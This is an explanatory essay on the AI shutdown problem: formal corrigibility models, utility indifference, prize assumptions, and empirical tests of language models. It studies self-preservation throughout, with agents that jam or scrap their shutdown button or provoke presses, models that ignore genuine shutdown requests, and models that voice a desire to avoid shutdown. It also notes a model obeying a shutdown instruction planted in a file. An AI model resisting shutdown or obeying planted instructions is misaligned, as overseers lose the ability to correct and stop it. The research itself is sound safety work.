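# What a solution to the AI shutdown problem may assume: background assumptions in a formal prize

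## What is the shutdown problem, and what does a formal statement of it contain?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes that instruction, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues presented the original formal model in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, and they studied shutdown, the crudest correction, as a simple model of other corrections. In this literature, "the button" means whatever channel carries the instruction, and "the overseer" is the person or group who decides whether to use it.

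An engineer can make a simple program stop at the press of a key. The shutdown problem arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking access to the shutdown button, talking the overseer out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button.

Researchers have proposed many solutions, each with a proof or an argument that holds inside some model. Anyone offering a prize for a formal solution would have to say what an entry must show and what it may assume. No prize with a fixed list of permitted assumptions seems to exist, so the rules of such a prize are largely hypothetical. The nearest real case is the AI Alignment Awards contest of 2022–23.

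### Why most goals favour staying on

Whatever an agent's goal, it can usually achieve more of it by staying on, because it can achieve nothing further once it is off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't depend on the agent fearing death. Thornley notes that talk of what an agent "wants" can be shorthand for how it acts.

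For example, a delivery robot works for two hours and can deliver ten parcels in each. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. This robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers. After the first hour, the overseer may press the shutdown button. If the robot doesn't interfere with the button, the probability of a press is 0.5. The robot then faces a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Here the outcomes are 10 parcels and 20 parcels, each with probability 0.5. The lottery's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, is 15.

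Now suppose the robot can use part of the first hour to jam the button. It then makes two fewer deliveries, but the chance of a press falls to 0.1. The new lottery is 8 parcels with probability 0.1 and 18 with probability 0.9, with an expected utility of 17. An expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, jams the button. A policy is a complete plan that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may observe. An example is "jam the button, then deliver if nobody has pressed it and stop if somebody has".

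This does not depend on parcels, so many authors expect the same incentive under almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks they conclude this too quickly. An agent may have several goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation, so showing that staying on serves one goal does not show that it serves the goals taken together. Many goals would also fare badly in a catastrophe, so an argument about shutdown in general does not automatically cover the catastrophic cases that worry people most. The objection is fair, but it offers a designer limited reassurance. Thornley wants a shutdown button because nobody yet knows how to make sure an agent has the right goals in the right proportions.

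Evidence from current systems is mixed. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave them to seven recent language models, 63,000 times in all. The models could use a tool to check that a request carried the operator's signature. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on a set of software-repair tasks, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In the developer conversations, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason, though Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish what caused the behaviour.

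The same researchers also found the opposite failure. When they removed the signature check and hid a shutdown request in a file that the model read during its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. An agent that stops whenever any text tells it to therefore doesn't solve the problem either. The 2015 model leaves out this difficulty because its agent always observes correctly whether someone has pressed the button.

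### The model of 2015

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁, then makes an observation, o, and finally takes a second action, a₂. The observation tells the agent, among other things, whether the programmers have pressed the button. For each first action, the agent has a probability distribution over observations, p(o; a₁). The model represents interference as a first action that lowers the probability of a press, such as jamming the button or soothing the programmers.

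A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent reasons backwards, first finding the best second action for every pair of first action and observation. It then chooses the a₁ that maximizes the sum of p(o; a₁) × U(a₁, o, a₂) over all observations.

The designers have to write U, and they have two ingredients. One is a normal utility function, a first and possibly flawed attempt to state what they want from the agent. The other is a shutdown utility function, which gives the agent reason to shut down. Soares and colleagues ask for a combination that meets at least five desiderata:

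1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is another system that the agent builds or directs and that may outlast its shutdown.)
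5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the normal utility function.

The obvious combination uses the normal function when nobody has pressed the button and the shutdown function when somebody has, but this can give the delivery robot a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose that after a press the robot scores a fixed amount c for shutting down, however many parcels it has delivered. Leaving the button alone then has an expected score of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × c, and jamming it has an expected score of 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × c, so the robot jams the button whenever c is below 15.5. If the robot could instead give up the same two deliveries to provoke a press, raising the probability of a press to 0.9, it would do so whenever c is above 20.5.

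Soares and colleagues prove in general that too low a reward for shutdown violates the second desideratum and too high a reward violates the third. They consider too high a reward potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

For the robot, values of c between 15.5 and 20.5 are safe, but only because interference loses it two parcels. As that loss shrinks towards zero, the safe range narrows towards 20, which is exactly what the robot would have earned by carrying on. Utility indifference is based on giving the agent exactly that amount. Soares and colleagues examine this approach and find it inadequate, and they offer no solution that meets all five desiderata.

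The five conditions may also not be the right ones. Soares and colleagues admit that the fourth and fifth are in tension, since they leave open how much time and effort an agent should give up to keep its subagents under control. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claims to have a design that satisfies all five. In a later version of the paper, he describes a case in which an agent provably satisfies them but is still less corrigible than one would ideally like.

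### Other statements of the requirement

Thornley reduces the list to three conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. He leaves out subagents and says that his notion is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers repairing a broken button and letting people modify the agent. He replaces "maximise the normal utility function" with "pursue goals competently", which matters because an agent can be competent without having a utility function. His basic notion is preference between lotteries over trajectories. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and the probabilities in a lottery are the agent's own beliefs. This wider setting lets him prove theorems about agents that the 2015 results do not cover.

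*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) takes a different, causal approach. In its model, an agent's first decision influences a human's request, which influences a second decision. That decision influences whether shutdown occurs, and shutdown affects the human's utility. The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it can open a new chat window after the user asks.

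Carey and Everitt use separate variables for shutdown and the agent's decision to obey, and they count shutdown as having happened only when any subagents have stopped too. An agent that sincerely complies but has already built helpers that nobody can stop has therefore not shut down. Separating the variables also covers cases where a human cuts the power, whatever the agent decides.

They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties:

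- *Obedience*: if one sets the request to "shut down", shutdown follows with probability one, even in situations where the human would never in fact have asked.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, on what they know, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it. The agent must behave in such a way that this holds.
- *Caution*: stopping the agent never leaves the human below a neutral level of expected utility. Without this clause an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

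All three concern behaviour and its consequences, whereas the 2015 desiderata concern incentives. A tester therefore need not look inside the agent or assume anything about how it works, but all three allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it, because it does good on balance.

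Thorstad instead asks for shutdown only in stated circumstances C and replaces the button with a request in any form. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to disaster. He is mainly interested in the version in which C covers only situations where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Without the ban, however, the requirement again allows an agent that misbehaves in order to be stopped, unless another clause excludes it.

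Three invented agents bring out the differences. The verdicts below follow the letter of each statement and use the catastrophic version of Thorstad's.

| An agent that ... | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Carey and Everitt | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuts itself down but leaves its subagents running | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| harmlessly talks the overseer into pressing the button | fails | fails | can pass | passes |
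| ignores the button when carrying on would not be catastrophic | fails | fails | fails | passes |

### Requirement, background assumptions and standard of proof

An entry is a claimed solution submitted to the prize. The requirement is what an entry must show that its agent does, and the statements above are candidates for it. Background assumptions are what an entry may take as true without showing it. The standard of proof is what counts as showing something, which might be an exact theorem, a bound on the probability of failure, a simulation, or a test of a trained system. Thornley expects a full solution to combine conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions make it shut down properly, and a method of training agents to satisfy them. A prize for the proof alone would require much less than a full solution.

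What one version of the shutdown problem requires, another may assume. Arbital's encyclopaedia article *Utility indifference* isolates what it calls the switch problem, which is to make an AI change from one utility function to another at the press of a button. The AI must also preserve the button and try neither to prevent nor to cause a press. The article presents this as a subproblem that assumes a satisfactory shutdown utility function, so an entrant doesn't have to find one, although finding one was part of the original problem.

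Most of the disagreement concerns four background assumptions. One is that the designers know the relevant utility function. Soares and colleagues take both of their utility functions as given, but in a footnote they call the assumption about the shutdown function "unrealistic". An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately gave up control of its machinery, and it is not obvious what it should do instead. Carey and Everitt face a harder version of this problem, because vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. They note that designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need to instruct it.

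The overseer's rationality is also in dispute. The 2015 model does not specify whether the programmers press the button at the right moments. Vigilance adds that assumption, but it is a strong one, because it requires the overseer to ask for shutdown whenever stopping the agent would be better.

A third assumption is that the agent starts with a complete model of how its actions change the world, including the button and the agent itself, and never needs to revise it. In the 2015 model, the agent is given the probabilities p(o; a₁). Holtman goes further and simulates an agent that predicts perfectly by running a copy of its universe's physics.

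Finally, many entries would describe an explicit expected-utility maximiser, an agent that maximises a utility function its designers wrote down. Holtman's proofs concern such agents. Nobody wrote such a function into the language models that Biyani and colleagues tested, and Thornley remarks that even the engineers who oversee the training of such systems have little idea what goes on inside them.

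### How assumptions can carry a theorem

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. In this model, an agent can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human to decide. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms: deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and task reward. The deference term has the largest weight and is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. According to the main theorem, every optimal policy waits for the human whenever waiting is possible.

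For example, if the task reward lies between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without waiting loses 86 points on the deference term, while the truthfulness, impact and task terms together can vary by at most 85. So the agent waits whatever the task is, because the designer has made the reward for waiting larger than anything it could gain by not waiting.

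Nayebi treats subagents similarly. When he extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, he defines creation so that every new agent inherits the same five values, which makes the fourth desideratum of 2015 true by definition.

These stipulations don't make the mathematics wrong. Nayebi also bounds how fast the probability of failure grows if the agent learns the five terms imperfectly, and he says that the framework is not a turn-key solution for current language models. But the main theorem assumes an agent that already values waiting for a human above everything else and can tell waiting from not waiting. Many people use "the shutdown problem" to mean the problem of producing such an agent.

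Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) follow the same pattern in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They adopt Thornley's three conditions and report that they can meet them by giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. Obedience follows almost immediately from that priority. The preference they need depends on context, since the agent should prefer shutdown when the human has asked for it and prefer to continue otherwise. They acknowledge that this is hard to learn from data about what people prefer.

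## When is an assumption fair, and when does it give the problem away?

### The contest of 2022–23

In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards announced two contests. One was on the shutdown problem, and the other was on goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the project $75,000. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

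Entrants to the shutdown contest began with a 500-word submission. They could propose a solution if they explained how it addressed the core difficulties in the 2015 paper and how it might fail. They could also define the problem more rigorously, strengthen an existing approach, identify a new obstacle, or suggest another way of thinking about corrigibility. The organisers said they did not expect newcomers to find a full solution, and one of their aims was to discover promising researchers.

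A commenter on the announcement quoted scoring weights from the official rules: 25 per cent for understanding a core problem, 50 per cent for explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced the field, and 25 per cent for explaining the proposal's limitations. The organisers replied that they had posted an old version of the rules by accident, so the judges may not have used these weights. The contest set no list of permitted assumptions, and none of these criteria directly covers what an entry may assume. An entrant could earn marks for limitations by admitting to a strong assumption, but the criteria don't specify which assumptions are too strong.

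Another commenter, who was helping to run a different prize with a more precise rubric, warned that subjective criteria and judges from a small research community would look suspicious to outsiders. The organisers agreed that precise criteria were preferable, other things being equal, but thought that many core problems in alignment, including corrigibility, had not been "sufficiently well-operationalized" to allow them.

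AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions across the two topics. In the shutdown contest, the judges awarded final prizes to Elliott Thornley, Maximilian Snyder, Elliot Nelson, and a team of four that included Ethan Perez. The prizes totaled $39,000.

| Winner | Prize | Question the entry addresses | What the entry relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley | $16,000 | Which condition on an agent's preferences should designers give up? | Designers can train an agent to have the preferences he describes |
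| Snyder | $11,000 | Can an agent satisfy two attractive conditions on its choices at once? | A utility function, and a probability of shutdown for each action |
| Perez, Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen | $6,000 | What answers do existing language models give to questions about shutdown and many other topics? | Written answers are useful evidence about a model |
| Nelson | $6,000 | How could shutdown be valuable to an agent that is unsure of its goal? | Overseers can correct the agent's beliefs after shutdown |

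These entries answer different questions. Snyder proves an impossibility result and designs no agent. Perez's team used language models to write test questions and produced 154 datasets. Among other things, they found that more training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Their work is evidence that the problem exists, and it contains no formal model of an agent. (Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the other three shared the money.)

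A rule about assumptions would have affected the four entries very differently. If the organisers had barred entrants from assuming a utility function, Snyder's proof would have had no subject, but the language-model tests would have been unaffected. A rule that every entry must prove its agent safe would have excluded those tests. The judges partly rewarded entrants for their choice of assumptions. Nate Soares, a judge and the lead author of the 2015 paper, praised Thornley for breaking the problem into finer assumptions and arguing about which of them designers could feasibly weaken.

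### Is the technical problem already solved?

Commenting under the AI Alignment Awards announcement, Koen Holtman, whose 2019 design appears in section 1, divided corrigibility into a technical problem and a policy problem. The technical problem is inventing methods that make AI more corrigible, and the policy problem is forcing people to use those methods even when doing so costs them money. He considered the technical problem "mostly solved", even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and wanted the contest to attract essays on policy.

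When another commenter asked for evidence, Holtman gave an annotated list of papers, several of them his own. He explained that such work typically starts by stating corrigibility, or some component of it, as a mathematical property. The researcher then constructs an agent in enough detail to show that it has the property, at least for part of its lifetime or "under some boundary assumptions".

Two readers were unconvinced. One, Simon, argued that a powerful AGI would have to search for ways to reach a goal, because fixed patterns learned from people would not take it far beyond what people can do. He gave the example of solving quantum gravity. He thought a theoretical solution to corrigibility has to deal with agents that search this way, and he expected the listed designs to produce agents that were either unimpressive or still dangerous.

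The other reader judged Holtman's 2019 paper to be a mathematical solution to a toy problem. This reader still thought it would be "a big deal" if Holtman had solved the version that Soares and colleagues could not solve. But the reader thought the hard part of alignment was the complicated relation between a training procedure and the model it produces, which a good utility function on paper doesn't settle.

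Neither of them challenged a step in a proof. Simon had not yet read the paper Holtman recommended to him. The second reader had read less than half of the 2019 paper and reported only broken subscripts and a typo. So the exchange is no evidence that the mathematics is right, but they weren't disagreeing about the mathematics.

Holtman and two readers disagreed about what a solution may assume. Simon would not let a solution assume an agent that does without ordinary goal-directed search. Holtman accepted that useful AI needs some kind of optimisation, but said his agents could count as an exception because of how they evaluate consequences. The second reader would not let a solution assume that designers can install the objective they have written down. Holtman answered that his later papers spell out a machine-learning version, and that until somebody builds an AGI, everyone is speculating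 about how hard it will be to make one corrigible.

The third assumption came from Holtman, who said he was optimistic partly because he expected competent regulators to ban certain dangerous AGI architectures. If they do, a corrigibility method has to work only for the designs that remain legal. Someone who doubts that regulators will impose such bans could accept every theorem on Holtman's list and still consider the technical problem open.

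The second reader came close to this diagnosis, granting that Holtman's claim might be true of "formally-specified environments" but calling it false and misleading as a claim about making a real AGI corrigible. A prize for corrigibility in formally specified environments might already have a winner, but a prize for making a real AGI corrigible would have to permit far fewer assumptions.

Holtman's list also includes an assumption that everyone should agree gives the problem away. If someone has an infinitely competent superintelligence that obeys every verbal command absolutely, they can command it to become corrigible, and it will. Holtman calls this result trivial, since it already assumes the obedience that a shutdown prize would pay for.

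### What a proof checker can settle

Checking the theorems more carefully would not end the dispute, because the dispute is not about them. A recent case from mathematics shows how much a check can establish when people already agree on the statement being proved.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

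They could do this quickly because the statement was already fixed in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project that produced the statement well before anyone had a proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly, and several others checked the proof. A program can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only the three standard ones.

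No such program can tell whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The example states this for Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so the statement is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement all the same. The post also notes that of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem of the paper. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

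Anyone who tried to prove the Fermat statement would soon discover the mistake, because a false statement can't be proved. Xena makes a related point about a machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra. No human seems to have carefully checked all the definitions in the theorem's formal statement, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it.

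A formal shutdown theorem would not have this protection, because the likely mistake is to assume too much, and an extra assumption can only make a theorem easier to prove. Checking a list of axioms would not reveal an assumption contained in a definition. For example, Nayebi defines creating an agent so that every new agent inherits its creator's safety values, and such a check would miss this.

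The terms of a prize can cause trouble even when the problem has an agreed statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. In December 2026, The Week, in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quoted the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as telling the BBC that it had not decided whether to pay. He said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, they require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years in which mathematicians come to accept the solution, and they don't mention AI. The organisers of a shutdown prize would have to write the problem statement as well as the rules, and people would have to decide whether the statement assumes the right things.

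### Five tests for an assumption

Nobody seems to have published a list of tests for making that decision. The five questions below are a synthesis:

1. If the assumption were true, would the overseer still need a button?
2. Can the assumption fail in the same event that makes shutdown necessary?
3. How much must the designers build without error?
4. Can all the entry's assumptions hold together?
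5. What happens if an assumption is slightly false?

Much of the reasoning comes from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017). The paper criticises the idea that a value learner will be safe to shut down. A value learner is an agent that tries to maximise the overseer's utility, which it infers from the overseer's behaviour. Carey explains what a shutdown button is for, asks how much of a system has to be free of errors, and objects to one design because it is brittle. The question about failing in the same event generalises from his examples. The question about holding together develops a remark Soares made as a contest judge.

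An assumption that removes the need for a button, or that contradicts the entry's other assumptions, should disqualify the entry. The other three questions are matters of degree. Carey acknowledges that a shutdown button can work only if some part of the system works.

#### The need for a button

According to Carey, a shutdown button is meant to stop a system when all other assurances have failed, for example because the system is ignoring its operators. If an entry assumes that those other assurances hold, the button has no use. Suppose an entrant assumes that the delivery robot from section 1 always acts as a fully informed overseer would wish. The overseer then never has a reason to stop it, and a proof that it would stop has no practical value. Holtman's perfectly obedient superintelligence fails for a similar reason, since its owner could tell it to stop.

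An assumption can be fair even if it makes trouble less likely. An entrant may reasonably assume that the robot's wheels work, because the overseer could still need to stop it for many other reasons. Some stronger assumptions are also fair. For example, an entrant might assume that a value learner starts with accurate beliefs about what its overseer might want. A button is still useful then, because pressing it gives the agent information it lacked. The difficulty arises when those initial beliefs are inaccurate.

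#### Failing at the wrong moment

Carey shows the difficulty with a small game. A human advises an agent, which then decides for itself between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action is worth 1 to the human. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human's preferences that only the human knows. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50.

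The agent has the correct formula in 90 per cent of cases, but in the other 10 per cent a programmer has made a sign error and the agent uses 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative however well the human plays.

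If we add a shutdown option that the human can recommend after the agent has taken the risky action but before the damage occurs, the faulty agent ignores the recommendation. It could learn at most the value of θ from the advice, and it prefers to carry on for either value.

In this game, the assumption that the agent has the correct formula holds nine times out of ten, but it is false in exactly the cases for which the human wants a shutdown option. A judge should therefore ask how likely an assumption is to hold when somebody has good reason to press the button, because its overall probability can be very misleading.

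A safety check can share the fault it is supposed to detect. Carey considers a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which an agent follows human instructions for a fixed number of steps, then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the model predicts well, the agent starts to act on its own judgement; otherwise it defers to the human permanently. But suppose the agent's model treats a better and a worse action as the same, and the agent always performs the worse one. It will predict the human's instructions perfectly, pass the check and keep performing the worse action, so if the better action is shutting down, it will never shut down.

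The same worry applies to Holtman's hope for regulation. A developer careless enough to build a banned design seems more likely than most to end up with a system that needs to be shut down.

#### The amount that must be free of errors

Carey then changes the game so that the agent is hard-coded to shut down when told to. The human can now advise the safe action and, if the agent takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. This strategy is worth 1 when the agent has the correct formula and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. The sign error remains, but it no longer causes the loss of 50.

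The safety theorems for value learners depend on much more than the small piece of code that the hard-coded agent relies on. The designers need a correct prior (the probabilities the agent assigns before seeing any evidence) and a correct formula for the human's reward. The agent also has to distinguish correctly between different types of action. Exact reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so the designers would have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of serious errors. Carey therefore prefers a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify rigorously, and that works even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere.

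An entrant should not get credit for a small module merely because it contains no errors. In another version of the game, the agent can take a route that avoids the point at which the human can shut it down. The faulty agent takes that route, and the loss of 50 returns even though the module contains no error. Carey therefore adds that the agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have some small incentive to keep it. Both conditions should hold across a broad range of errors in the rest of the system.

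These further conditions are a large part of the shutdown problem. Assuming a verified module is modest if the entrant then proves that the agent will leave it alone, but an entrant who assumes that as well has very little left to prove. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a value learner that meets the conditions, but he didn't describe one.

#### Assumptions that contradict each other

Anything follows logically from a contradiction. In section 1, leaving the button alone gave the delivery robot an expected 15 parcels and jamming it gave 17. Suppose an entrant keeps those numbers and assumes both that the robot always chooses the option with the most expected parcels and that it never jams the button. These assumptions contradict each other, so the entrant can validly prove that the robot shuts down on command and also that it flies, and a proof checker would accept both proofs.

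The contradiction is easy to see among three assumptions about parcels, but a contradiction may be harder to see among thirty assumptions about beliefs, preferences and subagents. A prize could guard against this by requiring each entrant to supply at least one example, however simple, in which all the assumptions are true. The example would show that the theorem applies to at least one case, though not that its assumptions are realistic.

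Impossibility results help with a related problem, where conditions each look desirable but no agent can satisfy them all. Snyder's two conditions, for example, together force an agent into circular preferences. In his comment for AI Alignment Awards, Soares suggested using the result to examine other proposals by asking which condition each one gives up and how it justifies that choice. An entrant who claims to keep both has made a mistake that a judge can look for.

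#### Assumptions that are almost true

Carey also tests a simple version of utility indifference, in which an agent that has reached the button gets as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. If avoiding the button lowers the agent's utility by a trivial amount, even the faulty agent lets the human shut it down, and the human can again get 0.9 on average. If avoiding the button raises the agent's utility by a trivial amount, the faulty agent avoids it, and the game's expected value is negative again. Carey sees no reason to expect a loss rather than a gain, since the agent might, for instance, find another use for the physical or computational resources that make up the button.

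A theorem that assumes a small cost may be valid and still offer almost no reassurance, because a tiny change in the environment can reverse its conclusion. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent between avoiding shutdown and accepting it doesn't help either, because its choice is then often undefined. If it breaks ties by deferring to the human, it will defer whenever it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

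An unrealistic assumption can still be acceptable if small departures from it do only small damage. Nayebi bounds how quickly the probability of failure grows as learning errors accumulate, which is useful for this reason, whatever one thinks of his other assumptions. A prize could require every entry to include such a bound for each assumption that is unlikely to hold exactly. Demanding certainty instead would be a mistake. As Holtman pointed out in the AI Alignment Awards discussion, if corrigibility means 100 per cent safety, nobody can prove that an AI has it, because the people who build the AI and check the proof are fallible.

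## May an entry take the agent's utility function as given?

Most formal treatments of the shutdown problem begin by giving the agent a utility function. Whether a prize should let entrants do the same depends on what it means for the function to be "known". It may mean that the designers can write the function down, that the agent is certain which function to maximise, or that the function captures what the overseer wants.

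### Three readings of "known"

The delivery robot from section 1 maximises the number of parcels it delivers. Its designers can write this goal in a line of code, and the robot can be certain of it. But suppose the overseer also wants the robot to avoid knocking people over. The robot's utility function is then known in the first two senses but still wrong, so the overseer needs a working button. The same is true of the sign error in Carey's game.

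Designers can write down a utility function without understanding it. In *Utility indifference* (2010), which shares its title with Arbital's article, Armstrong imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if it turns against humanity. The designers could stop it from fighting over the detonator by making destruction worth as much to it as successful defection. If they could find the value of defection in its utility function, they would simply lower that value, but Armstrong's method needs only access to the function and the ability to change or check it. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise describe adjustments designers could make to a reward too complex for people to understand fully.

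An entrant who assumes that the agent is certain of its utility function takes on a harder design problem. A value learner may treat a press of the shutdown button as evidence about what the overseer wants, but an agent that is already certain learns nothing about its goal from the press. Uncertainty does not always solve the problem, though. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

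If the agent's utility function is the one the overseer wants, the shutdown button is nearly pointless. Carey and Everitt conclude that an algorithm that takes the human's utility function as an input would not be a satisfactory solution, because a corrigible system is supposed to help its operators even when its utility function contains errors. Their own algorithm picks the best policy among those that guarantee obedience, vigilance and caution. Vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility, so the same objection counts against using that algorithm directly. A button could still be useful if an agent with the right goal had false beliefs about the world, and Carey and Everitt note that obedience could still help if the human's values changed.

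The 2015 model has two utility functions that need different treatment. Soares and colleagues call the normal function untrusted, so they assume it only in the first two senses. After a press, however, the agent maximises the shutdown function, so that function has to specify a safe shutdown correctly. This is easy for a program that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world, since it can save its state and turn off the power. It is much harder for an agent that must first dispose of dangerous materials, because the agent may satisfy the wording of that instruction in a way nobody intended.

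### Utility indifference, step by step

Utility indifference is the best-known attempt to combine the two functions. For a given first action, let n be the expected normal utility if nobody presses the button, s the expected shutdown utility if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. Without any correction, the action is worth

(1 − p) × n + p × s.

Unless n and s are equal, the agent can gain by changing the odds of a press. To remove that incentive, the designers add a compensation f to the agent's utility after a press, and choose it so that the two cases are worth the same:

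s + f = n, so f = n − s.

The action is now worth (1 − p) × n + p × (s + n − s), which equals n, so its value no longer depends on p, the probability of a press.

For example, suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. Without compensation, cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 raises its expected utility from 6 to 9.2, so it would give up as much as 3.2 to make that change. If it receives 8 in compensation for a press, it expects 10 either way and has nothing to gain by changing the odds. The delivery robot also leaves its button alone, because in an unpressed run it would deliver 20 parcels if it didn't jam the button and 18 if it did.

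The agent still shuts down after a press. Its first action has already fixed the compensation, so the second action that maximises shutdown utility plus compensation is the one that maximises shutdown utility alone.

Compensation fixed in advance would not work for an agent that runs for longer. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a button press than it did before. The designers therefore need a rule that recalculates the compensation for every possible history. The rule also works only while it remains possible both that the button is pressed and that it isn't. If the agent becomes certain that somebody will press it, n becomes an average over cases that cannot occur, and the calculation divides zero by zero. Partly for this reason, Armstrong preferred to tie the explosives to something like a quantum measurement,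 which is more reliably random than an overseer's decision.

### What indifference leaves out

Suppose the agent can scrap the part of itself that carries out a shutdown and use the freed resources to gain 0.1 in normal utility. If somebody then presses the button, the shutdown function assigns the result a very low value, say −50.

| | Keep the shutdown part | Scrap it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10.1 |
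| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 2 | −50 |
| Compensation | 8 | 60.1 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10 | 10.1 |

The agent scraps the part. The compensation rises to cover the loss of 52 after a press, so only the unpressed case affects the choice. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss. Their example is an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but it would not spend any computing time on this.

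The problem is the minus sign in n − s, which lets the agent collect more compensation the worse shutdown goes. It breaks a rule of thumb from Arbital's article: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

The agent also has a strange incentive to arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent wants to remove it. In effect, the agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, and it would bet on that at any odds.

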